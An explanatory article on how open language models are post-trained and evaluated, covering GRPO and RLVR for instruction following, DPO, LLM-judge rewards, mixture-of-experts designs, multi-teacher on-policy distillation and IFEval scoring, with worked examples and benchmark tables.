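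At first the gains were small, with RLVR raising Tülu 3's IFEval score by up to 1.3 points over the version trained with DPO. RLVR helped more when Ai2 applied it straight after SFT, but the best final models went through DPO before RLVR. Ai2 later retrained the 8-billion-parameter model with a newer algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), and the new version beat the original on almost all of its tests, according to Ai2's *Welcome to Open Instruct*.

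### How GRPO works

With PPO, a developer has to train a second model, often about as large as the first, to predict how much reward to expect. That prediction is the baseline for deciding whether an answer did better or worse than usual. GRPO, which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), instead compares several answers to the same prompt:

1. The model writes a group of answers to one prompt.
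2. A verifier or reward model gives each answer a reward.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each one and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This gives the answer's advantage.
4. Training makes every token in an answer with a positive advantage more likely, and every token in an answer with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose a user asks for a description of a raincoat in exactly three sentences, with no commas and with the word "waterproof". The model writes four answers, which meet 3, 2, 2 and 1 of these constraints. If each constraint is worth one point, the average reward is 2, and the four rewards differ from it by +1, 0, 0 and −1. The average squared difference is 0.5, so the standard deviation is 0.71. Dividing each difference by the standard deviation gives advantages of about +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41.

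The first answer becomes more likely and the last one less likely, while the two in the middle have no direct effect. (This uses the definition in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), which divides the sum of squares by the size of the group. Some software divides by one less, which would give 1.22 in place of 1.41.)

The choice of reward changes what the model learns. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes the common all-or-nothing reward, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for any other. The same four answers would then have rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0 and advantages of +1.73, −0.58, −0.58 and −0.58. The model would get no credit for meeting two constraints instead of one.

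GRPO also limits how far a single batch can move the model. For each token, let ρ be its probability under the updated model divided by its probability when the answer was written, and let A be the answer's advantage. Training maximises the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

The clip function replaces any ρ outside the range with the nearest limit. If ε is 0.2 and a token in the best answer had a probability of 0.30, raising it beyond 0.36 does not increase the objective further. As in PPO, a KL penalty usually keeps the model close to a reference model.

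If all the answers in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. Very easy and very hard prompts therefore waste computing time. Larger groups help because they are more likely to contain both successes and failures. DeepSeek used 64 answers per question, and the experiments on constraints described below used 16.

Dividing by the standard deviation has the side effect of giving extra weight to prompts where nearly all the answers get the same result, as Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) discusses. With all-or-nothing rewards, a single success among 16 answers has an advantage of 3.87, while each success has an advantage of 1 when eight of the 16 succeed. Some researchers leave out the division for this reason, but then a rare success on a hard prompt counts for less, even though it may be just what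 the model needs to learn from.

### Training on many kinds of constraint

Ai2's first attempt may have gained little on IFEval because of its training data. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger gains from using GRPO with a wider range of constraints. IFEval has only 25 types of constraint, and many developers train on the same ones. Pyatkin and colleagues wrote 29 new types for training, called IFTrain, each with its own verifier. One is to put every word in square brackets, and another is to use no full stops. They also built a new test, IFBench, with 58 types that don't appear in the training data.

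The 60,000 to 100,000 training prompts were ordinary requests with constraints added from IFTrain and IFEval. Constraints that contradict each other were listed so that they would not be combined. The reward was a weighted sum over the constraints that an answer met. A typical run took about a day on eight GPUs.

This training raised the IFEval score of the DPO version of Tülu 3 8B from 81.1 to 92.2 and its IFBench score from 25.5 to 44.6. The paper's text gives the final IFBench score as 45.9, but this is probably a mistake, since its tables give 44.6 and list 45.9 for a different model, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct. With either score, the model still failed more than half of the prompts with unfamiliar constraints, and the general quality of its answers fell somewhat.

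Several smaller experiments varied the training data:

- **Number of constraints.** The prompts had up to one, two and so on up to six constraints. Training with up to five or six worked better than stopping at three, even though IFEval prompts have at most three constraints and IFBench prompts at most two.
- **Seen and unseen types.** The researchers trained on all of IFTrain plus 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 of IFEval's types. The IFEval score was highest with all 25. The IFBench score depended much less on how many IFEval types the model had practised.
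- **Ranges of values.** A constraint such as "at most N sentences" can use different numbers in training and testing. Models trained on values of 20 to 40 and tested on 1 to 20 did worse than models trained on the test range. Training on a wider range that included the test values was as good as training on the test range itself, and often better.
- **Missing categories.** Leaving out all the constraints on length or on keywords hurt the IFEval score most. Leaving out those on capital letters or on format made hardly any difference.

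A model that had learned to count sentences should handle 10 as easily as 30. The lower scores in the experiment on ranges suggest that the model had partly learned what answers of a certain length look like. The most obvious remedy is to vary the training data.

Pyatkin and colleagues also applied the method directly to base models, using a template with instructions to reason before answering. These models did better on unfamiliar constraints than models that had already been post-trained. Llama 3.1 8B reached 54.1 on IFBench this way, against 44.6 for the Tülu model built on the same base. But the base models could write up to 10,240 tokens during training, while the others were limited to 2,048, so the advantage may well come from the reasoning rather than from skipping the earlier stages.

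Qwen2.5 7B Instruct scored higher on IFBench after training on a mixture of single-turn and multi-turn conversations than after training on either kind alone. In the multi-turn version of IFBench, the user asks for an answer and then asks the model to rewrite it to meet a constraint. Training only on such conversations lowered the model's single-turn score to 34.7, compared with 45.9 after single-turn training. The mixture raised it to 54.8 and also gave the best multi-turn score, 72.9.

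### DPO or reinforcement learning?

A verifier can also produce pairs for DPO. Pyatkin and colleagues had five models answer prompts that each contained up to five constraints. For 31,751 prompts, they paired an answer that met every constraint with an answer that broke at least one. They then trained models on these prompts with either DPO or GRPO.

| Starting model | Test | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
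| Tülu 3 8B after SFT | IFEval | 76.9 | 85.8 |
| Tülu 3 8B after SFT | IFBench | 25.2 | 28.6 |
| Tülu 3 8B after DPO | IFEval | 79.7 | 89.7 |
| Tülu 3 8B after DPO | IFBench | 29.3 | 30.6 |

GRPO beat DPO by 9 to 10 points on IFEval but only slightly on IFBench. DPO could learn only from prompts that some model had already answered perfectly. Even the best of the five models met every constraint on only 26% of the prompts, and 54% of the models' successes were on prompts with a single constraint, compared with only 2% on prompts with five. GRPO can also learn from partly correct answers, such as one that meets three constraints out of five.

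The comparison also mixes the effect of the training method with that of the answers used, because DPO trained on stored answers from other models while GRPO trained on the model's own fresh ones. In the experiments by Lanchantin and colleagues, most of the gap disappeared when DPO was also run online, using fresh answers from the model. GRPO reached a win rate of 59% on AlpacaEval, compared with 63% for online DPO, and the two were about equal on maths.

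Xu and colleagues found something similar for instruction following. They trained the same SFT version of the 8-billion-parameter Apertus 1.5 in several ways and tested the resulting models on IFEval and the multi-turn Multi-IF, with thinking mode off.

| Training after SFT | IFEval | Multi-IF |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.2 | 74.0 |
| Offline DPO | 80.0 | 77.2 |
| Online DPO | 86.1 | 81.4 |
| RLVR | 85.8 | 83.0 |
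| RLVR, then online DPO | 89.6 | 84.5 |

Online DPO did as well as RLVR on IFEval, which is surprising because it used an LLM judge's helpfulness scores rather than a program that checked the constraints. About 15% of the prompts came from collections that focus on precise instructions, and the judge was apparently good enough at detecting when an answer ignored them. Using both methods worked best, so their benefits seem to overlap only partly.

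Neither comparison in the table is perfectly controlled. The offline and online runs used different judges and different versions of the DPO loss, so fresh answers may not explain the whole gap of 6 points on IFEval. The RLVR stage also covered maths, code and other subjects, and only 23% of its prompts were about following instructions. It might have done better with more of them.

For the larger Apertus, with 70 billion parameters, the preference stage also corrected a problem caused by RLVR, which had cut the average answer on three chat benchmarks from 367 tokens after SFT to 253. Offline DPO followed by online DPO raised the average to 495 tokens and the AlpacaEval score from 25.9 to 59.4. Some of the increase in score may reflect a bias toward longer answers in the judging. The model followed constraints almost as well as before, with its IFEval score falling from 90.8 to 89.8 and its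 Multi-IF score from 86.3 to 85.7.

Online DPO alone was not enough at 70 billion parameters, because it made the answers short and brittle. When Xu and colleagues tried the smaller model's settings on the previous Apertus model of that size, its answers shrank from 280 to 160 tokens and its coding score fell from 60.5 to 44.3. A lower learning rate and a higher β prevented the collapse. For the new model, they first ran offline DPO to restore the length of the answers, then ran online DPO.

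### Combining code with an LLM judge

Peng and colleagues divide constraints into hard ones, which simple code can check, and soft ones, such as "suitable for a nervous beginner", which need judgement. Their method, VerIF, uses code to check length, format and keywords, and uses QwQ-32B, an open-weight model that reasons before it answers, to judge everything else.

They first tested the checkers on pairs of answers, where one answer broke a constraint and the checker had to pick the other. When the broken constraint was hard, code picked correctly 61% of the time and QwQ 32%. When it was soft, code was correct 13% of the time and QwQ 48%. The scores are low partly because a checker that passes or fails both answers can't choose between them. Even so, they show that neither checker can replace the other, and that QwQ is far from reliable on soft constraints.

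Peng and colleagues built their training prompts from existing answers. A language model described constraints that each answer already met, such as its style, and a script added length limits based on the answer's actual length. This avoids impossible combinations of constraints, since at least one answer is known to meet them all. The resulting 22,000 prompts have 6.2 constraints on average, and about 78% of the constraints are soft. The code and the judge each score an answer 1 if it meets all the constraints they check and 0 otherwise, and the reward is the average of the two scores.

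Peng and colleagues trained the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B with GRPO, then repeated the training with parts of the checking removed. The table shows scores on IFEval, on the third turn of Multi-IF and on CFBench, which covers a broad range of constraint types.

| Checks used in training | IFEval | Multi-IF, turn 3 | CFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 68.4 | 40.3 | 63 |
| Code for hard, QwQ for soft | 84.5 | 54.0 | 72 |
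| QwQ for both | 81.7 | 51.2 | 70 |
| QwQ for soft only | 76.2 | 52.0 | 73 |
| Code for hard only | 74.7 | 46.0 | 59 |
| Code for hard, Qwen2.5-72B for soft | 76.9 | 48.5 | 71 |

The full method did best on IFEval and Multi-IF. Training with code checks alone gave the smallest gain on both and left the model worse on CFBench than before training. It did worse than training with QwQ's soft checks even on IFEval, where code can check every constraint. The most likely reason is that 78% of the constraints in the training data were soft, so the code-only reward didn't cover most of what each prompt asked for. Pyatkin and colleagues got excellent IFEval scores from code checks alone, but code could check every constraint in their prompts.

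The quality of the judge mattered a great deal. Replacing QwQ with Qwen2.5-72B, which is more than twice as large but doesn't reason at length before answering, lowered the IFEval score by 7.6 points. The judge has to check all the soft constraints at once, so a model that works through them step by step probably has an advantage.

Lanchantin and colleagues also found that different kinds of reward can complement each other. When they trained only on users' open-ended requests with a reward model, accuracy on a set of 500 maths problems fell from 47% to 35%. When they added maths problems whose answers were checked by a program, accuracy rose to 57%, and the AlpacaEval win rate was slightly higher than with the reward model alone.

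The main drawback of an LLM judge is that it is slow. QwQ ran on eight GPUs and took about three minutes to score each batch, roughly 80% of the time for a training step. Peng and colleagues therefore trained a 7-billion-parameter judge on 130,000 of QwQ's verdicts. It used one GPU and took two minutes per batch. The model trained with this smaller judge scored 80.0 on IFEval, 4.5 points below the version trained with QwQ.

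## How are current open models built from start to finish?

A developer chooses a model's size and structure before training it. Those choices largely determine who can run the model and how quickly it responds.

### Dense and mixture-of-experts models

A dense model, such as Apertus 1.5, uses every weight to process every token. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model has many parallel blocks of weights, called experts, in each layer and uses only a few of them for each token. A small network called the router scores the experts, and the layer runs the ones with the highest scores and combines their outputs. The router learns which experts to use during training, and nobody assigns them subjects such as law or cooking.

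*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a medium-sized model. In each MoE layer, the router picks ten of 512 experts for each token, and one further expert processes every token. The model has 80 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion per token, fewer than half as many as the smaller Apertus. It still needs about ten times as much memory (160 gigabytes against 16, at two bytes per weight) because the next token might require any of the experts.

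Moonshot's *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a far larger model, whose router picks 16 of 896 experts. K3 has nearly three times as many parameters as its predecessor, described in *Kimi K2* (2025). DeepSeek V4 Pro falls between them in size, according to genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*.

| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Context window (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
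| Apertus 1.5, smaller | 8 billion | 8 billion | 262,144 |
| Apertus 1.5, larger | 70 billion | 70 billion | 262,144 |
| AliceAI 80B-A3B | 80 billion | 3 billion | 262,144 |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | about 128,000 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 1 million |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 1 million |

The larger Apertus model uses more parameters per token than DeepSeek V4 Pro, even though DeepSeek V4 Pro has 23 times as many in total. This difference is why nearly all the largest open-weight models now use a mixture-of-experts (MoE) design.

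Post-training can also reduce the storage a model needs. At two bytes per weight, K3 would take up 5.6 terabytes, but the download is 1.56 terabytes. According to *Kimi K3*, a summary on the blog ArXivIQ, Moonshot used post-training to adapt the experts' weights to a four-bit format.

### Context length and thinking mode

The context window is the most text a model can take into account at once. It has to hold the system's instructions, the whole conversation and the answer being written. Ordinary attention, the part of the network that lets tokens draw on earlier ones, compares each token with every token before it, so doubling the length quadruples this computation.

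K3 and the AliceAI model both replace three in four of their attention layers with layers that keep a fixed-size record of the earlier text, so the computation in those layers grows only in proportion to the text's length. A fixed-size record can't hold every detail, so every fourth layer keeps full attention.

Developers usually leave long texts until late in training. The AliceAI model was first trained on 17.5 trillion tokens with a context window of 8,192 tokens. Its developers then used 50 billion tokens to extend the window to 32,768 and 240 billion to extend it to 262,144. They used more tokens for the final extension because a longer stage at 32,768 had not improved the long-context scores much. In the last stage, they trained the model on 280 billion tokens of reasoning data. Unlike GPT-3, a base model from 2026 may therefore have been trained on a great deal of worked reasoning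 before post-training begins.

The developer must also decide whether to build thinking mode into the same model or release a separate thinking model. DeepSeek had separate models until August 2025, when V3.1 combined them. In the Interconnects podcast episode *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, Nathan Lambert, who worked with Timbers on post-training at Ai2, says that everyone who has combined the two modes found the training miserable, but that companies need a single model when they run it for users.

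Apertus 1.5 has an on-off setting for thinking, while K3 has three levels of effort. At launch, K3 offered only the highest, according to Kimi (2026), Moonshot's own site. Adding a setting to the chat template isn't enough to make it work. In their SFT experiments, Xu and colleagues found that switching thinking on did not reliably make the model reason, so they had to insert the opening reasoning marker themselves for the tests.

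### Tülu 3 and Olmo 3

Ai2's Tülu 3, from November 2024, established the standard open recipe of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then direct preference optimization (DPO), then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Only its post-training was fully open, because it started from Meta's Llama base models, whose training data is not public. A month later, Ai2 applied the same recipe to its own base model, OLMo 2.

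Olmo 3 followed in November 2025. Ai2 trained a base model in three stages: general pretraining, a shorter "midtraining" stage on selected data, and an extension to long texts. The recipe then splits into three branches. The Think branch produces a reasoning model and the Instruct branch produces one that answers directly. Both go through SFT, DPO and RLVR. The third branch, RL-Zero, lets researchers study reinforcement learning that starts from the base model. DeepSeek had tried this approach with R1-Zero, the predecessor of its reasoning model R1.

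The supervised data for Olmo 3 came largely from Qwen and DeepSeek models. Lambert suspects that this is why DPO still helps Ai2 when most leading developers have dropped it. Text from another model differs a lot from what the base model would write, so training on it leaves flaws, and DPO fixes some of them. A developer whose supervised data comes from earlier versions of its own model has fewer flaws to fix. Lambert says this is a guess. Timbers thinks fashion may be part of the explanation, and points out that Nvidia reported large gains from a traditional stage of training on human preferences in Nemotron 3 Super.

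Ai2 added reasoning to its existing recipe instead of reproducing the one DeepSeek used for R1, which relied on much more reinforcement learning. Lambert believes Ai2's choice was easier but left less room for later improvement. He also doubts that DeepSeek's approach would have helped at Olmo's size, between 7 and about 30 billion parameters.

### Apertus 1.5 from start to finish

Apertus 1.5 shows what such a recipe looks like in full, including the parts that went wrong. Xu and colleagues started from Apertus 1.0, which had trained on 15 trillion tokens of text, and took these steps:

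1. **Continued pretraining.** The smaller model trained on about 4 trillion more tokens and the larger on 2 trillion. The new data added images and audio, and the context window grew fourfold.
2. **SFT.** Both models trained on example conversations, in sequences of up to 16,384 tokens.
3. **Long-context SFT.** The sequences grew to 262,144 tokens.
4. **RLVR.** Programs checked the models' answers.
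5. **DPO.** The smaller model had only online DPO, and the larger had offline DPO first.
6. **Charter training.** Only the released version of the smaller model had this stage.

Some of the SFT data teaches a model when not to call tools. If every example that mentions a tool also uses it, the model may learn to call tools whenever they are available. Xu and colleagues therefore added tool descriptions to 131,557 conversations in which the assistant answers without using a tool. They also tested adding images and audio to SFT and found that it did not harm the model's text performance overall.

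SFT did seriously damage performance on long texts. On RULER, which tests finding and using information in long texts, the smaller model's score at 262,144 tokens fell from 54.8 to 8.3. Scores on short texts stayed the same, so a developer who tested only those would have missed the problem. Xu and colleagues attribute the drop to the short SFT examples, which train attention to favour nearby text. A model with this fault would probably also lose track of an instruction at the start of a very long conversation.

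To repair it, Xu and colleagues added the long-context SFT stage, with about 35 billion tokens for the smaller model. Most of this was short material, to preserve what the model had already learned. Images and audio supplied nearly all the long examples, and long texts made up only 1% of the tokens. The long texts were artificial tasks with answers that a program can check, such as finding planted facts or picking out the most common words. RULER also includes a common-words task, so it is a slightly favorable test of this repair. The team compared saved versions of the model at several text lengths and started reinforcement learning from the best one.

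The RLVR stage drew on 349,300 prompts:

| Subject | Prompts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | 100,000 | 29% |
| Instruction following | 80,000 | 23% |
| Image tasks | 50,000 | 14% |
| Reasoning puzzles in 12 languages | 50,000 | 14% |
| Programming | 37,200 | 11% |
| Working with tables | 27,000 | 8% |
| Riddles and law exams | 5,100 | 1% |

A program earned a reward only if it passed every test. Xu and colleagues trained one version of the model with thinking off and another with a mix of on and off, and the mix did better. They didn't keep thinking on throughout because the reasoning became too long and the model rarely called tools.

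Practical limits, as well as theory, shaped this stage. Xu and colleagues removed the tool-use prompts because the outside servers that ran the tools couldn't keep up. The smaller model trained for 480 steps, or about a million answers, and its test scores were still rising when training ended.

DPO then raised the average score on the developers' own set of benchmarks by 5.5 points for the smaller model and 5.9 for the larger. It also cut the larger model's rate of broken outputs from 10.6% to 3.3%.

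### Training on feedback from a charter

The last stage uses the Apertus charter, a public document that sets out principles for how the models should behave. The method, self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), doesn't require anyone to write model answers:

1. The model answers a prompt.
2. A judge, Qwen3.6-27B, reads the answer and the charter and writes advice on how to follow the charter more closely.
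3. The software adds the advice to the prompt and calculates how likely the model would now be to write each token of its original answer.
4. Training moves the model's probabilities without the advice toward those it had with the advice.

Suppose the model gives a one-sided answer to a political question, and the judge advises it to acknowledge the disagreement. Adding that advice to the prompt would make the model less likely to write "obviously". Training makes the model less likely to write that word even without the advice.

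For this small stage, Xu and colleagues used 8,354 prompts on safety and values and trained for two hours on 128 GPUs. They also tried having the model criticise its own answers. This aligned it better with the charter than Qwen's feedback did (a 73% win rate against 67%) but lowered maths scores by about 3%, so they kept Qwen.

The DPO stage, which trained on general preferences and never used the charter, had already raised both models' charter-alignment scores by more than 20 points. The larger model did worse at maths after early attempts at charter training, so Xu and colleagues released it without this stage. They later traced the fault to inconsistent tokenizer settings, so the two training runs had converted text to tokens differently. With the settings corrected, charter training improved charter alignment by only 2.4%.

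### Merging specialists into one model

In the charter stage, the teacher is the model itself with extra advice. Several leading open-weight developers now use a similar method with separate teachers. They train a specialist for each domain, such as maths or programming, then combine the specialists' abilities in one general model. This is called multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD). "On-policy" means the general model, the student, learns from text it has written itself.

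For V3.2, in December 2025, DeepSeek trained six specialists, used their answers as SFT data for a general model and finished with a single mixed run of GRPO. For V4, in April 2026, it combined more than ten specialists using MOPD, a method Xiaomi had introduced in January with MiMo-V2-Flash.

The merge works like this:

1. The student, usually a general model after SFT, answers a prompt.
2. The software sends the answer to the specialist for that kind of prompt.
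3. At every position in the answer, the specialist gives its own probabilities for the next token.
4. Training moves the student's probabilities toward the specialist's.

The distance between the two sets of probabilities is the reverse KL divergence. If the student gives token v a probability of s(v) and the teacher gives it t(v), the divergence at one position is the sum over all tokens of

s(v) · ln[s(v) / t(v)]

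This is the same measure as the KL penalty in reinforcement learning, with the specialist in place of the reference model.

Imagine that a user has forbidden commas, and the student is about to write either a full stop or a comma. The student gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, while an instruction-following specialist gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence is

0.7 × ln(0.7/0.9) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.1) = −0.18 + 0.33 = 0.15

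Reverse KL divergence weights each term by the student's probability, while forward KL divergence weights it by the teacher's and would be 0.12 here. The difference matters more when the student gives a high probability to something the teacher would almost never write. If the teacher gave the comma a probability of only 0.001, the reverse divergence would rise to 1.46 but the forward one only to 0.35. Reverse KL is therefore good at training a student out of writing things the teacher rarely would. It is less good at teaching the full range of the teacher's answers, because it lets the student settle on the most likely ones.

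MOPD also gives much more detailed feedback than RLVR. If a 300-word answer contains one forbidden comma, GRPO gives every token in the answer the same advantage, while a specialist model in MOPD can give the comma a low score and the other tokens high ones.

*Open-MOPD* (2026), which presents an open recipe for merging maths, programming and instruction-following specialists, describes another benefit of training on the student's own text. With ordinary SFT, the student trains only on situations that arise in the teacher's text. When asked for 100 words, a good teacher rarely reaches word 95 with half the explanation still to come, but a student often does. With MOPD, the student learns what the specialist would write next in that situation.

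Developers differ in how much of the specialist's output they use. *Motif 3* (2026), which describes a model with seven specialists, uses only the specialist's probability for the token the student wrote. In the example above, the student's reward would be ln(0.9/0.7), or 0.25, for the full stop and ln(0.1/0.3), or −1.10, for the comma. The student writes the full stop 70% of the time and the comma 30%, so its average reward is −0.15, the negative of the divergence. The reward for any one token is a noisy estimate of that average.

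Using the whole vocabulary removes that noise, but the software has to handle more than 100,000 probabilities for every token of every answer. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) still uses the whole vocabulary to merge twelve specialists. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) does too, but merges only two, one for reasoning and agentic tasks (long tasks that involve tools) and the other for helpfulness, safety and conversation.

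The Motif and Solar developers use no other reward at this stage, so if an instruction-following specialist has learned to miscount sentences, nothing in the merge will correct the error. Xiaomi's method can also include a verifier's reward, according to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026).

### Does the merge preserve what the specialists learned?

On maths and programming tests, *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) reports that the merged model matches or beats the best specialist in most domains. Nvidia's results for Nemotron 3 Ultra are more mixed. The company measures the share of the gap between the starting student and the specialist that the merge closed. If a student improved from 60 to 75 and its specialist scored 80, the merge would have closed 15 of the 20 points, or 75%. Timbers, looking at Nvidia's table with Lambert, saw a significant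 but not huge gap remaining on most tests.

Nvidia also found that specialists from very different training pipelines did not merge well. If the student and the specialist learned from different SFT data, the student may write text that the specialist would never produce, which makes the specialist's probabilities a poor guide. Nvidia had this problem because it developed the models in parallel.

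It isn't clear that on-policy distillation is worth the extra effort. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) cites a finding that well-tuned distillation on fixed data does as well as MOPD. The same work found that merging the specialists' weights directly recovers most of the gains with far less compute. Timbers says he doesn't know how much better MOPD is than SFT on the specialists' answers. Microsoft used SFT on answers from three specialists to train MAI-Thinking-1, followed by a final run of reinforcement learning.

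### Five recipes from 2026

The table shows what five developers did after SFT. It relies mainly on Interconnects, and on genaiassembling for Kimi K3.

| Model | Developer and date | Training after SFT |
|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2-Flash | Xiaomi, January | About six specialists, then MOPD |
| GLM-5 | Z.ai, February | Reinforcement learning on reasoning, then agentic tasks, then general requests |
| DeepSeek V4 | DeepSeek, April | More than ten specialists, then MOPD over the whole vocabulary |
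| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Nvidia, June | RLVR, then MOPD in two rounds with more than ten specialists |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot, July | Nine specialists, then MOPD |

Nemotron 3 Ultra is an MoE model with 550 billion parameters, according to *On-Policy Attention Linearization* (2026). Nvidia merged its specialist models in two rounds because some worked better when added after others. Timbers believes that the RLVR stage before the merge covers subjects for which Nvidia had no specialist.

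Moonshot's nine specialists come from three domains (general, agentic and coding) and three levels of thinking effort. During the merge, the student learns from a different specialist depending on the effort setting, so it also learns how long to think. According to the ArXivIQ summary, Moonshot also caps the reward for each token to prevent a few extreme disagreements from dominating the training.

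GLM-5 is the hardest to classify. A diagram of its recipe includes "cross-stage distillation", but Lambert counts it among the models that don't use on-policy distillation. He warns that recipes may be more alike than they look, because each developer chooses what to describe and how. Developers can also disagree on details. During reinforcement learning, the Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 teams both changed the temperature, which controls how varied the sampled answers are. Timbers recalls that one team recommended starting high and ending low, and the other the reverse.

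### Why the recipes differ

One reason to train specialists is that reinforcement learning on many subjects at once can make a model better at some and worse at others. The developer also has to rerun all of that training when one part changes. A specialist takes less compute to train and is easier to fix.

Results for Kimi K3.1 Pro suggest that training a model on many subjects together doesn't have to make it worse at any of them. Kimi announced the model in October as a version of K3 with much more post-training. The company used joint reinforcement learning across hundreds of domains and reported consistent gains in all of them. But K3 had already been through a merge of specialist models, so joint training may depend on starting from the specialists' work.

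Lambert and Timbers argue that the organisation matters as well. A company can give each specialist model to a separate team and let the teams work at the same time. Lambert describes complicated post-training as "wrangling an org chart", and says that building Olmo 3 stretched Ai2 to its organisational limits. Olmo 3's recipe stayed close to Tülu 3's partly because Ai2 could not coordinate many more people.

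They know Ai2 from the inside, so their explanation is good evidence about Olmo, but it is weaker as a general account. Microsoft is a huge company, yet its recipe was conservative, which Lambert attributes to the team being new. The Motif and Solar models come from much smaller companies and have seven and twelve specialists, respectively. Experience and existing software probably matter as much as headcount, and Nvidia's trouble with mismatched specialists shows that parallel teams also create problems.

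### What developers withhold

Apertus and Olmo 3 are fully open, so their developers withhold little. Xu and colleagues release saved versions from the main stages of post-training, so anyone can check, for example, whether a refusal first appeared after SFT or after DPO.

Xiaomi, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot publish weights and describe their methods, but they keep most of their training data private. Moonshot at first disclosed even less about K3. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, written at the launch, lists the number of active parameters and the training methods among the missing details, but the technical report later supplied both. Diogenes's notes on the release, *Kimi K3*, count six code repositories under permissive licences, including the system that ran K3's practice environments. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported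 that Moonshot released those weights in early November. They have a custom licence like K3's.

Lambert would like Nvidia to release some of the specialist models used to build Nemotron 3 Ultra, not just data. With those and the student model from just before the merge, outside researchers could repeat the merge under different conditions and measure what each specialist contributes.

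## How can a program check whether an instruction was followed?

A program can check a constraint only if someone can write an exact test for it, such as searching for a comma. There is no such test for "write with a funny tone", because people disagree about what is funny. IFEval and IFBench leave such constraints out, so scoring is fast and inexpensive, and the same answer always gets the same score.

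### IFEval's prompts

Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), a team at Google and Yale, introduced IFEval in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*. The test has 541 prompts with up to three constraints each, drawn from 25 types:

| Group | Types | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Format | 6 | Give exactly four bullet points |
| Keywords | 4 | Use the word "replied" at least twice |
| Length | 4 | Write at least 400 words |
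| Upper and lower case | 3 | Use only capital letters |
| Added content | 2 | End with a postscript |
| Start and end | 2 | Finish with this exact phrase |
| Combinations | 2 | Repeat the request, then answer it |
| Language | 1 | Answer only in Korean |
| Punctuation | 1 | Use no commas |

The researchers made the prompts in four steps:

1. They added one to three randomly chosen constraints to the end of a simple prompt.
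2. They used a language model to find illogical prompts, and removed them.
3. They used a language model again to reword each remaining prompt.
4. They read every prompt and edited it by hand.

The second step was necessary because random constraints can conflict, as when a prompt asks for five paragraphs in under 20 words. The rewording makes it harder for a model to do well just by recognising a stock phrase.

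*Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists several errors that survived the final check. One prompt requires the "#" character at least four times, but the verifier could count only the letters a to z. Another requires the letter "o" at least six times, but the verifier requires fewer than six. A third requires the model to repeat a sentence that contains commas and also to avoid commas. There are only a few such prompts, but they would keep even a perfect model from scoring 100% on the original test.

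### Strict and loose scores

For the strict score, each verifier checks the answer exactly as the model wrote it. This can produce false negatives, where a verifier rejects an answer that did what the user asked. If an email has to end with a certain sentence and the model puts that sentence in bold, the raw text ends with two asterisks, so an exact comparison fails.

Zhou and colleagues therefore added a loose score, based on three changes to the answer:

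- remove the asterisks that mark bold and italic text
- remove the first line, which may be an introduction such as "Sure, here it is:"
- remove the last line, which may be a remark such as "Hope it helps."

The software can apply any combination of these three changes, including none, which gives eight versions of the answer. A constraint counts as met if any version passes.

Suppose a user asks for a film recommendation in at most 12 words, with no commas, ending with the exact phrase "Enjoy the film." The model writes three lines totaling 15 words: "Sure! Here it is:", "Watch Paddington 2. It is warm and funny." and, in bold, "Enjoy the film."

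| | Strict | Loose | A careful reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| No commas | Met | Met | Met |
| At most 12 words | Broken | Met | Broken |
| Ends with the phrase | Broken | Met | Met |
| Score by instruction | 33% | 100% | 67% |
| Score by prompt | 0% | 100% | 0% |

(IFEval calls each constraint an instruction, so the score by instruction is the share of constraints met. The score by prompt gives credit only if the answer meets all of them.)

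The strict score is wrong about the final phrase because of the asterisks. Loose scoring produces a false positive on length, because removing the first line leaves 11 words and the verifier then accepts an answer that was too long. Zhou and colleagues knew that loose scoring would cause such errors and recommended it only as a complement to the strict score.

A model's score can depend a lot on which of the four measures its developer reports. These were the original results:

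| Model | Prompt, strict | Prompt, loose | Instruction, strict | Instruction, loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 76.9 | 79.3 | 83.6 | 85.4 |
| PaLM 2 Small | 43.1 | 47.0 | 55.8 | 59.1 |

For PaLM 2 Small, a Google model, the highest figure is 16 points above the lowest, although all four describe the same answers.

### Why scores by prompt are lower

The score by prompt is lower because one failed constraint fails the whole prompt. If a model meets each of three constraints 90% of the time, and the failures are independent, it meets all three 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 73% of the time. With six constraints, it would meet all six 53% of the time.

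Failures may not be independent. The model would pass 90% of the prompts if it always broke all three constraints in the same answers, but only 70% if it never broke two in the same answer. GPT-4's gap was about 7 points, smaller than in the three-constraint example, partly because some IFEval prompts have only one constraint.

The score by prompt matters more to most users, because an answer that breaks one of three conditions usually has to be redone. The score by instruction is more useful for finding out what a model is bad at.

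### IFBench

By 2025, many models with as few as 2 billion parameters scored above 80% on IFEval, so the test was no longer much help in telling which model was better. IFBench, Pyatkin and colleagues' test of unfamiliar constraints, has 300 prompts covering 58 types of constraint that appear in neither IFEval nor IFTrain.

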